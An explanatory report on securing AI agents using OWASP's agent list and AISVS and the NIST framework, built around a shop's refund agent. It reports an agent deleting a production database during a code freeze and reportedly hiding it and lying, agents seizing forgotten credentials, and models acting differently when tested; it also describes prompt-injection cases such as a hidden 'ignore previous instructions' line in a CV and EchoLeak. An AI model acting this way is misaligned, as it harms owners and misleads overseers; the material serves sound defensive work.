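# Security Checklists for Developers of AI Agents and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

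## What AI agents, OWASP and the NIST framework are

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal. Developers who build one can draw on security guidance from two sources. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes short lists of risks and longer sets of requirements that a tester can check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0, January 2023; the NIST framework for short), which describes how an organisation should handle the risks of AI in general.

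### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes most such deployments as passive, meaning that the model responds to a prompt and pursues nothing further by itself. In an agent, a program runs the model repeatedly and acts on some of what it writes.

An online shop might use an AI agent for customer support. The agent reads incoming email, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200, and a member of staff handles anything larger. A customer might write that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked.

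1. The program gathers the text the model will need: the developer's standing instructions (the refund policy, the tone of replies), a description of each tool, any notes in memory about this customer, and the email.
2. The model processes all of it and outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that the surrounding software run a function. Here the function is the order lookup, and the request carries the number 4417.
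3. The program runs the lookup with a credential, a key that the order database accepts, and adds the result to the text: one kettle, $45, delivered on Tuesday.
4. The model processes the longer text and outputs a second tool call, for a refund of $45. The program sends this to the payment service with another credential, and the money moves.
5. The model drafts a reply to the customer and perhaps a note for memory. The loop stops when the model makes no more tool calls, or when the program reaches a limit on steps.

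Many agents also get information from other agents. The shop's agent might query the courier's agent for a parcel's location, and the answer is added to the same text as everything else. The tools may also be someone else's code, often connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking agents to external tools and data.

The model in this loop only writes text. Ordinary software turns some of that text into actions, such as calls to the payment service, so a wrong output becomes a wrong action without anyone checking it. If a chatbot wrongly tells an employee that order 4417 qualifies for a refund, the employee can look at the order and disagree. If the agent makes the same mistake, the shop pays the refund before anyone reads the output. The mistake also affects the next step, because the text now contains a record of a refund, and the model may save a note that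 this customer is entitled to one.

If the developer puts the $200 limit only in the standing instructions, the model will usually follow it but can still exceed it. If the refund function itself rejects larger amounts, the model cannot exceed the limit through that function. Even then, a limit on each refund doesn't cap the total, so the model could still give out $10,000 in fifty refunds of $200.

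### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, as Chhabra and colleagues explain, the attacker is the person using the agent. Their example is an attacker who gets a customer-support chatbot to disregard its guidelines, extract sensitive information from internal sources and perhaps send emails. In the indirect form, the attacker supplies content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a database record, and the user may be innocent. The Record gave the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling screening software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The software could carry out the line as a command instead of only reading it.

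Email to the support agent falls between direct and indirect prompt injection. The sender is a customer, and so in one sense the user, but the agent reads the message as incoming content, which makes any instruction in it indirect on the usual definition. The agent cannot simply ignore emailed requests, because acting on them is its job. It has to grant "please refund my kettle" and refuse "please refund all my orders, the manager has agreed", even though the two requests are worded similarly.

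Chhabra and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a mid-2025 exploit against Microsoft Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). An email containing a crafted prompt could make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

A language model can't simply learn to tell instructions from data, because it has no separate channel for each. Older software can keep them apart. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a careless program pastes it into its own query. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the query and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model instead receives the standing instructions, the email and the lookup result as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning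 over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers try to separate instructions from data by running detectors that look for injection attempts, training models to rank real instructions above lookalikes in the data, and marking which part of the text is data. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* objects that all of these impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it. A model can get better at respecting the marking, but an attacker can search for wording that defeats this learned tendency. Chhabra and colleagues cite tests in which attackers who adapted their text had a 50% attack success rate (the share of attempts that work) against eight defences built for indirect injection. Those tests date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak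 evidence about current models. The worry about adaptive attackers is harder to dismiss, and the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. For example, a stranger who cannot log in to the shop's payment service can write to the agent, which can log in. If nobody can rule out this confusion, the developer has to limit what a confused agent can do, and much of that work happens outside the model.

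### Where attacks and faults enter the support agent

The inbox is the obvious way in, but nearly every part of the loop adds text or powers of its own.

| Part of the agent | How an attacker could use it | What could go wrong with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Email and attachments | Puts instructions in the message, in text that the formatting hides, or in a photo of the "damaged" item | A customer writes "cancel everything" and means one order |
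| Standing instructions | Edits them, after breaking into the developer's systems | The policy never defines "damaged" |
| Order lookup | Types instructions into the delivery-notes field at checkout, for the tool to return weeks later | The record is out of date |
| Tools from other suppliers | Changes the code, or the description that the model reads | One tool counts in cents and another in dollars |
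| Memory | Gets the agent to save "this customer has approval for all refunds" | The agent saves a wrong note and relies on it for months |
| Credentials | Steals a key, or steers an agent whose key opens too much | A test version of the agent holds the live payment key |
| The courier's agent | Sends instructions inside a parcel update | It reports the wrong parcel as lost |
| The model | Tampers with the data that trained it | It picks the wrong order or makes up a policy |

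Several of the attacks are hard for a person to see. Chhabra and colleagues describe work in which researchers hid instructions for web-browsing agents in a page's code, where a human visitor wouldn't see them. A single such trigger could collect login credentials from many platforms. They also cite studies that planted instructions in images, so even a photo of a cracked kettle could carry an attack. An attacker can also plant a note in an agent's memory in March that does its damage in June, after everyone has forgotten the email. The survey also cites an experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which every agent tested was vulnerable to attacks that exploit trust between agents, and 94.4% were vulnerable to prompt injection. Newer agents may well do better, but a developer has little reason to trust a message more because another agent sent it.

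The right-hand column deserves as much attention as the middle one. Chhabra and colleagues count some of these cases as unintentional prompt injection, in which a badly worded request overrides the developer's instructions or a long conversation drifts until the agent behaves differently. NIST takes a similarly wide view of incidents. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The shop loses $200 sent to the wrong card whether the cause is an attack or a mistake, but the remedies differ. A filter that looks for hostile text won't prevent a confusion between cents and dollars, while a cap in the refund function limits the loss in both cases.

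### Who OWASP and NIST are

OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose contributors, largely volunteers, write free guidance on software security. Programmers know it best for its Top 10 list of risks in web applications. Its work on AI includes the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) and two more Top 10 lists. One covers applications built on language models (the OWASP LLM list, now in an edition from August 2026). The other is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 (the OWASP agent list), with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) published the agent list on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. It offers the list as a starting point for "builders, defenders, and decision-makers", and a programmer can read an entry and recognise the code it concerns.

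NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. According to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, NIST works with outside stakeholders to develop voluntary standards, guidelines, best practices and risk-management frameworks for AI. It does not license AI products or fine the companies that make them. NIST wrote the framework for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whether a bank, a hospital or the online shop, so the text tends to be general. It wrote SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, for the narrower purpose of protecting federal information systems, though private companies use it as well.

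The NIST framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies on AI risk and decides who is responsible for them. Under Map, it works out what a particular system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks, using numbers where possible. Under Manage, it decides which risks to treat first, acts on them and prepares for incidents. Each function has categories, which are divided into subcategories, and each subcategory is an outcome described in one sentence.

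### Four kinds of document

Readers can do different things with each of these documents, though people often call them all "the standards". One hazard in the shop, a planted email that triggers a refund, is enough to show the difference.

Developers use a risk list, such as the OWASP agent list, to learn what can go wrong. For example, attackers plant instructions in content that agents read. The list doesn't set criteria that a team can pass or fail, so it is odd for a vendor to claim to be "compliant with the OWASP Top 10".

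A verification standard, such as AISVS, states what must be true of the system. It consists of requirements, which are statements that a named test or inspection can show to be met or not met. For the shop, one requirement might be that the refund function rejects any amount above $200, whatever the model outputs. A tester can check this by requesting a refund of $201 and seeing whether the function rejects it.

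Security teams use control catalogues to learn which measures exist. The main American catalogue is SP 800-53. Its controls are technical or organisational measures that reduce a risk, and they cover areas such as access, logging and incident response. No system needs all of them, so NIST is developing control overlays, which select and adapt controls for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the proposed cases.

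A risk framework like NIST's covers how an organisation makes decisions, including whether software should issue refunds at all, who sets the $200 limit, and who reviews the losses each month. The shop could follow the framework in good faith and still ship a refund function with no cap if nobody had turned the $200 limit into a requirement for a programmer to build and a tester to check.

The distinctions are not strict, since OWASP's risk entries also contain advice on prevention. A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one document to the corresponding entries in another. It can show that two documents cover the same subject, but it cannot provide a test of whether an outcome has been achieved.

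### From "AI" to "SI"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. According to Wiley Rein, it directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their communications, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The order applies to new documents, so existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until someone amends them.

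The new federal term "superintelligence" (SI) covers the same systems as "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which refers to the definition of artificial intelligence already in the US Code, roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The agent that refunds kettles is therefore an SI system in the federal sense. The technology industry typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the word does not have that meaning in NIST's titles.

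As a result, the same NIST work can appear under two names. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), but left earlier publications unchanged. NIST (2025) used "AI" in that year's edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, while the draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November covers "Agentic SI Systems". On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment as the successor to AI RMF 1.0. The diagram accompanying the announcement still includes Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

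The term "artificial intelligence" is still used outside the federal executive branch. Giella reports that California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using it, and that some federal departments use both the old and new terms on the same web page. OWASP is a private body and is not subject to the order, so developers will find the same software called "AI agents" in its lists and "SI agents" in NIST's newer drafts.

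## What OWASP publishes for agent developers and how a requirement is written

OWASP's publications for agent developers range from a list of ten risks to a standard with 191 requirements. A team can use the list to notice, for example, that a planted email could trigger a refund, and later use the standard to check that a safeguard against it is in place. Between those steps, someone has to write down exactly what the software must do.

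### The ten entries of the OWASP agent list

The entries cover the whole loop, from the text an agent reads to the person who approves its actions. One of the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, defines each in a sentence or so. In plainer words they come to this:

| Entry | What goes wrong | Part of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text hidden in an email or document steers the agent towards an attacker's aim. | Everything the model reads |
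| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent does harm with tools that it has permission to use. | Tool calls |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have, often through a credential that a user or another agent passed along. | Credentials |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or outside agent that the system loads turns out to be fake or tampered with. | Third-party components |
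| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution (RCE) | The agent writes or runs harmful code. | Tools that run code or system commands |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory or document store distorts later tasks. | Memory and stored documents |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays a message between agents. | Links to other agents |
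| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One wrong output sets off a chain of automatic actions in connected agents. | Everything downstream of the agent |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent's explanation sounds convincing. | The human approval step |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and keeps acting, sometimes while hiding what it did. | The agent as a whole |

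Some early material uses different names for the entries. OWASP (2025) called ASI01 "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in its launch announcement, and some of Sotiropoulos's slides list ASI06 as "Memory & Context Injection." Referring to entries by number is safer.

One attack can involve several entries. Suppose an email persuades the shop's support agent that a customer deserves a $900 refund (ASI01). The agent saves this claim in a note (ASI06), then passes the case with a confident summary to a staff member, who approves the refund (ASI09). A team that sorts its risks by entry will count this attack three times, which does no harm as long as somebody stops the attack at one of the three points.

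ASI08 and ASI10 don't require an attacker. Sotiropoulos's example of ASI08, a cascade, is a security agent that misreads ordinary network traffic as an attack, which leads other agents to shut systems down. The example for ASI10 is a Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's production database and then, according to the customer, Jason Lemkin, hid the deletion and lied about it.

Each entry describes the risk and gives examples, prevention tips, attack scenarios and references, according to the AI testing company Giskard (2025). For ASI02, Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker writes an input that makes the agent treat current records as old. The agent deletes them, then emails the summary and the affected data to an outsider. The agent has permission for every step, so a check on permissions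 alone would not detect the attack.

The slides also include advice on prevention, such as "Don't give agents broad privileges or open-ended tools." This is good advice, but two engineers at the shop could easily disagree about whether they had followed it.

### How the agent list and the LLM list divide the ground

The OWASP LLM list covers any application built on a language model, including a chatbot with no tools. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition, ahead of disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. The other seven entries are:

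- supply chain risks
- poisoned data and models
- unbounded consumption, which is runaway use of the model and the bill for it
- misinformation
- exposure of hidden context, such as the developer's standing instructions
- weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical indexes that many applications use to find documents
- improper handling of the model's output

The two lists overlap most on excessive agency, meaning that an application can do more than it should. It was sixth in the 2025 edition and is now third. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already covered excessive agency but felt it had to cover agent security in more depth. The agent list in effect splits that entry into several, so a tool with too many functions (ASI02) and a key that grants too much access (ASI03) become separate problems with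 separate fixes.

Prompt injection also appears on both lists, though ASI01 is named for the result rather than the technique. Other entries on the LLM list have no close match on the agent list, so a team that read only the agent list could miss them. For example, the support agent might invent a returns policy (misinformation), reveal its standing instructions to a customer (exposure of hidden context), or run up a large bill because someone sends it thousands of long emails (unbounded consumption).

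OWASP intends developers to use both the LLM list and the agent list. When the agent list came out, Steve Wilson described the LLM list, which he founded, as "a core, regularly updated resource" and said the project would keep the two aligned. OWASP (2026) announced the current edition of the LLM list on 2 September, together with a separate Agent Control Standard.

### What AISVS contains

OWASP modelled AISVS on its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), an older catalogue that testers use for web applications. OWASP wants every AISVS requirement to be verifiable, testable and implementable. Version 1.0 of AISVS has twelve chapters, which fall into four rough groups.

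| Subject | Chapters |
|---|---|
| The model and how it came about | 1 Training data; 3 Model lifecycle and change control; 6 Supply chain for models; 11 Adversarial robustness |
| What the model takes in and puts out | 2 Input validation; 7 Model behaviour and output control; 8 Memory, embeddings and vector databases |
| Agents and their tools | 9 Orchestration and agentic security; 10 MCP security |
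| The systems around the model | 4 Infrastructure, configuration and deployment; 5 Access control and identity; 12 Monitoring, logging and anomaly detection |

Agent developers will mostly use chapters 9 and 10. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article for the assurance firm LRQA, chapter 9 has requirements on execution budgets, human approval, tool isolation, agent identity and kill switches. Chapter 10's topics include which MCP servers an agent may use and how to screen what their tools return.

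Every requirement has a level. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI systems, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that deal with customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions. OWASP advises developers to aim for at least Level 2 in most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The support agent deals with customers and moves money, so the shop should aim for Level 2.

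In a working draft of chapter 9, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, each level adds to the one below. At Level 1, the software around the model must block financial transfers and other irreversible actions until a person approves them. At Level 2, the approval request must also show the full details, such as the amount and recipient, and each approval must expire and work only once. Level 3 adds tested ways to reverse an action where feasible.

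Each requirement also has an identifier made up of its chapter, section and number. C9.4.3 is the third requirement in the fourth section of chapter 9. OWASP recommends putting the version first, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because the numbers can change, and some already have. In the working draft, 9.4.3 was about audit logs that reveal tampering, and the requirement on rotating credentials, now 9.4.3, was 9.4.4. If a task in the shop's tracker reads only "do 9.4.3", one engineer could work on logs while another works on keys. OWASP locks each version once it is released, so the full identifier will keep its meaning.

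### What AISVS leaves to other documents

OWASP states that AISVS is not a governance framework and refers readers to the NIST framework, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and guides to the EU AI Act. AISVS is also not a risk-management framework, because it contains no method for assessing risk, and it does not recommend products.

AISVS can therefore help the shop check its $200 limit but not choose it. The AI RMF calls for outcomes that AISVS requirements could help achieve, but someone still has to match the requirements to the outcomes. OWASP describes AISVS as supplying the technical controls "that AI RMF references", which is only loosely true because the framework is years older than AISVS 1.0.

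AISVS also leaves out ordinary application security. According to the preface to a draft of version 1.0, organisations should also apply ASVS, which covers subjects that AISVS does not repeat, such as SQL injection. The shop could meet every AISVS requirement and still have an order lookup that is vulnerable to SQL injection.

### Turning vague advice into a requirement

According to the same preface, every requirement begins with "Verify that", and it should be possible to determine objectively, by testing, inspection or audit, whether a system conforms. The opening words alone don't make a requirement objective. For example, "Verify that the agent's permissions are limited" is no clearer than "Limit the agent's permissions".

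A requirement becomes checkable when it names a subject (the component it applies to), a condition that the subject must meet, a test of the condition, and the evidence to keep. The shop could get there in stages:

1. *Limit the agent's permissions.* One engineer thinks the refund policy in the standing instructions is enough. Another wants a separate credential for every tool. Both can say they have done it.
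2. *Limit what the support agent's credential can do at the payment service.* This names a subject, and one programmer can now be responsible for it. The subject is the credential because the payment service can enforce a limit on a credential, whereas a model only usually follows its instructions.
3. *With this credential, the payment service accepts refunds to the card that paid, up to a total of $200 per order, and rejects every other request.* This is the condition. The word "total" matters, since without it the agent could refund $150 twice on the same order.
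4. *In a test environment, a tester sends five requests to the payment service with this credential. A $200 refund on a new $300 order must succeed. A further refund of one cent on that order, a $50 refund on another order to a different card, a new charge, and a request for customers' card details must all fail.* The request that must succeed is there because a payment service that is switched off would reject everything and pass the other four.
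5. *The team keeps the credential's permission settings and a dated record of the five requests and responses, and repeats the test whenever anyone changes the settings.* With this evidence, someone who wasn't there can check the result a year later.

The tester in step 4 bypasses the model and sends the request straight to the payment service, which shows what happens when the model has already gone wrong. If the tester instead emailed the agent to ask for $300 and the agent refused, the shop would learn only that the model refused that wording on that day.

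The working draft of chapter 9 covers the same subject in requirement 9.6.1. The software that runs the agent must restrict which tools the agent can call and which values it can supply, and must block violations. That is much better than "limit the agent's permissions", but OWASP can't know the shop's tools or its $200 limit, so the shop has to fill them in. The shop's version is also incomplete because it caps each order but not the day's total. A daily cap needs its own requirement and test.

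### What v1.0-C9.4.3 leaves undefined

The full text of v1.0-C9.4.3 is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one and disabling the old one, so that a stolen copy eventually stops working.

The subject is fairly clear, although a team might wonder whether "agent identity credentials" include the key for the payment service or only the one the agent uses to identify itself. The condition is looser, because replacing keys every ten years would count as a defined schedule. The text also doesn't explicitly require the old key to stop working, so a careless team could issue a new key every month and leave the previous twelve active. It also doesn't include a test or specify any evidence.

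C9.4.3 in version 1.0 also doesn't address theft. It mentions only scheduled rotation, while the working draft also required rotation "on compromise indicators" and rapid revocation if the team suspected a compromise. An attacker with a stolen payment key can do most of the damage within an hour, so even monthly rotation would help little.

The shop could complete the requirement by stating that the support agent's payment key expires after at most 30 days, or within 15 minutes of a report that someone has stolen it, and that the old key then stops working. A tester checks the dates of the last three replacements, reports a theft as a drill, and tries the old key after 15 minutes. The team keeps the log of issued and revoked keys and the record of the failed attempt. The 30-day and 15-minute limits are the shop's own choices, and it should record its reasons for them.

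OWASP's research wiki helps with some of this. For each requirement, it describes the relevant attacks, concrete audit steps, the evidence to collect and known gaps. But the wiki is advice, so a team could ignore it and still meet C9.4.3 as written.

OWASP can't fairly be blamed for every missing number, since no single schedule would suit both an online shop and a power station. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft, accepts this and asks only for a method teams can use to work out what is good enough for each control. Its example is the draft's requirement to screen inputs for prompt injection with a set of rules or a classifier. The requirement gives no minimum detection rate, so a filter that caught one attack in ten would satisfy it.

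This gap is harder to fill than the one in C9.4.3, where the shop can pick 30 days and check a log. A detection rate depends on which attacks the tester tries, and a filter that stops 95% of last year's attacks may stop far fewer of next month's. *OWASP AISVS* (Komenda, 2026), a talk by one of the project's leaders, presents the standard as built on the idea that security should be "verifiable and measurable". The wording of the requirements supports "verifiable" better than "measurable".

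The blog post also warns that some models behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. This is a serious problem for tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it resists a planted instruction. The post concludes that this behavior makes every verification result suspect, but it doesn't affect tests that involve no model, such as the five requests to the payment service. This is another reason to put requirements on the software around the model wherever possible.

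### The V2 guide, and what to open first

OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, dated 10 November 2026 and subtitled "A Builder & Defender's Guide", explains how to design an agent in more detail than the agent list or AISVS. It covers secure architectures, identity and access, protection while the agent is running, supply chains and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. It succeeds a guide that was already available when the agent list came out. A team would use the list to learn that a stolen key is a danger, the guide to design a system in which agents hold safer keys, and AISVS to check the result.

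OWASP also publishes more specialised documents. *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* is a longer catalogue of threats, with four worked scenarios and step-by-step responses. The MCP Top 10, which is still in beta, lists risks for MCP alone.

The agent list is short and a good place for a small team to start. The team can compare it with a sketch of its own agent and cross out what doesn't apply. The shop, for example, could drop ASI05 if none of its tools run code. The Level 1 and Level 2 requirements in chapter 9 of AISVS come next, along with chapter 10 if the agent uses MCP. The V2 guide helps when design questions come up, and the LLM list is worth an hour before launch.

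There is a good reason to do chapter 9 first, because a limit on the payment credential still holds after an attack gets past screening for prompt injection. *The first real standard for AI security* recommends starting with chapter 2, which covers that screening and is also worth doing.

The post also estimates that a team renting its model from a provider controls "maybe 10%" of what AISVS covers. That looks too low for the shop, which decides what its agent remembers, which credentials the agent holds and what it logs, as well as everything in chapter 9. The post is right, though, that such a team can't inspect the training data and has to ask the provider for evidence.

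## Requirements for identity, permissions and tool calls

The limit on the payment credential is one of several controls that can stop the model's output from costing the shop money. Together they address four entries on the OWASP agent list: tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), unexpected code execution (ASI05) and exploitation of human trust (ASI09). These failures mostly involve access that somebody gave the agent or actions that it proposed and a person approved.

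The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its current task needs. OWASP's agent list adds a principle of "least agency", which the security vendor Aikido summarises as giving an agent the minimum autonomy required for safe, bounded tasks. If least privilege allows the support agent to use the refund function, least agency limits how much it may do there before a person checks.

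A $45 refund for one kettle is too simple to involve every control. Suppose instead that a small hotel has bought 40 kettles in order 5102, for $1,800. The manager writes that 12 arrived cracked and attaches a spreadsheet listing them. The correct refund is $540. The agent has to write a few lines of code to read the spreadsheet, and the amount is above the $200 it can pay without involving a member of staff.

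### Tools that can do more than the task needs

An agent can misuse its tools even when no one has broken into the system. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists unsafe chaining of tools, ambiguous instructions and manipulated tool outputs as causes. If the hotel's manager writes "please refund order 5102" and means only the cracked kettles, the agent could refund the full $1,800. Fidelis Security, another vendor, describes a support bot that should only look up orders but can also issue refunds, because its access token covers more than the task needs. An access token is a string that a service accepts as proof of permission, and is unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads.

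In 2025, a Replit agent deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, according to the security company Cycode. The agent's access evidently still allowed deletion, so the freeze depended on the agent following it. A credential that could only read production data would have blocked the deletion.

Few developers seem to write down permission limits for their agents. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories containing 6,145 agent configuration files. Under 1% of those files declared permission boundaries, compared with 33% of workflow files for GitHub Actions, a service that automates builds and tests. The comparison is only indicative, because the parser found 31 true positives and Madatha calls it fragile. Teams may also set permissions outside these files.

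The shop could require that the order lookup and the refund function use separate credentials, and that the lookup credential be read-only. A tester tries to issue a refund with the lookup credential, confirms that the payment service rejects the request, and checks that an ordinary lookup still works. Separate credentials add some upkeep, because someone has to issue and replace each one. Read-only access also makes the agent somewhat less useful, since it can't correct a misspelt address.

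Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that Steve Wilson also recommends read-only tools over general connectors. Constantin notes that Wilson, a leader of the LLM list, is also an executive at a security company. However, a team can follow this advice without buying anything.

Separate credentials help only if the agent can't find others with broader permissions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, warns that even an agent with strict limits may find orphaned credentials (forgotten keys) and use them to gain more access. Limiting the agent therefore includes removing old keys.

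### The agent's own identity and the confused deputy

NIST argues that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. Giving an agent an employee's login is often the quickest way to connect it, but the agent can then do everything that employee can. If a support agent uses the login of Maria from customer service, it may be able to issue refunds of $5,000, and the payment log will show that Maria made them.

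AISVS's working draft, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires at Level 1 that each running agent have a unique cryptographic identity and not reuse a user's credentials. A tester can make one refund through the agent and another by hand while logged in as an employee, then check that the payment log shows two different identities. The tester can also search the agent's configuration for employees' passwords.

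Giving an agent its own identity doesn't solve the confused-deputy problem. A stranger might write, "I manage the hotel, please refund order 5102." The agent has permission to issue refunds, but the stranger has no right to this one. If the agent requests the refund and the payment service checks only the agent's permission, the stranger gets the money.

When an agent acts for someone else, the working draft requires independent checks of the agent's own permissions and of what the person behind the request could authorise. If either is insufficient, the system must deny the action.

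The same fault can occur between agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes a low-privilege agent that passes plausible instructions to a higher-privilege one, and a manager agent that gives all of its own access to a worker agent with a narrow job.

Applying both checks is awkward for a shop that takes requests by email, because a sender's address is easy to forge. The shop could ask the customer to confirm the request from a logged-in account page, then attach that customer's identity to every later call. A tester would log in as one customer and send a refund request for another customer's order directly to the software that controls access to the payment service. The call must fail even though the agent is allowed to issue refunds.

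Honest customers have to take the extra step too, and those who checked out as guests have no account to log in to. The check also doesn't stop a real customer from lying about cracked kettles.

### An access token for one customer and one task

Many agents hold an API key, a fixed string that a service accepts from anyone who presents it. NIST notes that such keys don't prove who is calling, usually give broad access, and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. An access token that expires quickly and permits little is safer. The shop could issue one through OAuth 2.0, the common standard for delegated access:

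1. The hotel's manager confirms the request on the account page.
2. The program that runs the agent contacts the shop's authorisation server, proves the agent's identity and passes on the confirmation.
3. The server checks both and issues an access token for refunds on order 5102. The token works for ten minutes, and only at the payment service.
4. The program keeps the token and attaches it to the refund call. The model never receives it.

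Step 4 matters because a planted instruction could cause the model to copy a token into an email. The working draft therefore requires that credentials stay out of the text the model processes.

*AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an Internet-Draft proposal, defines a capability as a permitted action and its restrictions, which is roughly what the server issues in step 3. The shop can also use Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an existing method that makes the caller prove it holds a secret key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

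A tester tries to use the token on order 5103, at the customer database, after eleven minutes, and from a machine without the secret key. All four attempts must fail, and a valid refund must succeed.

A short token lifetime helps more against theft than against a hijacked agent, which can request another token. The authorisation server therefore has to refuse any request that isn't backed by a customer's confirmation. The server also adds a point of failure, and a slow task may outlast its token and have to start again.

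### Running code in a sandbox

Before requesting the refund, the agent has to count the cracked kettles, so it writes a short program that the surrounding software runs. Unexpected code execution happens when such a program does something harmful. The model might write a faulty command that deletes files, or hostile text in the spreadsheet might lead it to write a harmful one. If the code runs with all the rights of the shop's server, it can read any key stored there and use those keys to get around the limits on the access token.

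At Level 1, the working draft requires every tool to run in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what code can reach. Each tool may have only the file, network and system access its function needs, and must be stopped if it exceeds its limits on running time, memory or other resources.

For the hotel's spreadsheet, the sandbox needs a copy of one file but no network connection or credentials, and ten seconds is enough time. The surrounding software should accept only a whole number from 0 to 40 as the result, since the hotel bought 40 kettles.

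To check the sandbox, a tester runs programs that try to read a marker file outside it, contact a test server or loop forever. All of these attempts must fail, and a legitimate counting program must still work. Passing these tests doesn't rule out an unknown flaw in the sandbox software, which is a reason to keep valuable keys off that machine.

Sandboxes hinder coding agents more than they hinder the shop's agent, because so much coding work involves downloading packages and running commands. People also like to run agents on their own computers, under their own accounts. NIST expects this to continue and suggests a tightly controlled container, a common kind of sandbox, for such agents. The shop can more simply give its agent a fixed function that counts rows in a spreadsheet, so that the agent never needs to write code.

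A sandbox doesn't make the answer correct. If the program counts 21 kettles instead of 12, the result is still between 0 and 40, and the agent will request $945.

### Checking the call and its arguments

A policy check can inspect the model's refund call before the call reaches the payment service. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), places this check at a gateway outside the agent. The gateway also receives the identities of the agent and the user.

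The working draft requires ordinary application code or a policy engine to make every access decision. A statement from the model such as "the user is allowed to do this" must not affect the decision. The system must also make a new decision for each call, using current information, so a permission granted an hour ago isn't enough.

The check should cover the arguments, which are the values that the model fills in, as well as the choice of tool.

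| Argument | What the gateway checks | Example of what it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | The order belongs to the customer who confirmed the request | A refund on a stranger's order |
| Amount | It is positive and no more than the customer paid, less earlier refunds | $54,000 instead of $540, from confusing cents with dollars |
| Recipient | The call has no such field, because the payment service always uses the card that paid | A refund to an attacker's card |
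| Reason | It is one of a fixed set of codes | Hidden instructions for another agent that reads the record |

A tester sends the gateway four refund calls that it must reject: one for another customer's order, one for $1,800.01, one for minus $45 (which might turn the refund into a charge) and one with an extra recipient field. The gateway must let a correct $45 refund through and hold a correct $540 request for a member of staff.

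The gateway can reject impossible values but not every wrong one. The mistaken request for $945 passes every check in the table because the hotel paid $1,800. Strict rules also block some legitimate refunds, so a customer whose old card has expired will need help from staff. Someone also has to update the rules when the shop's policy changes.

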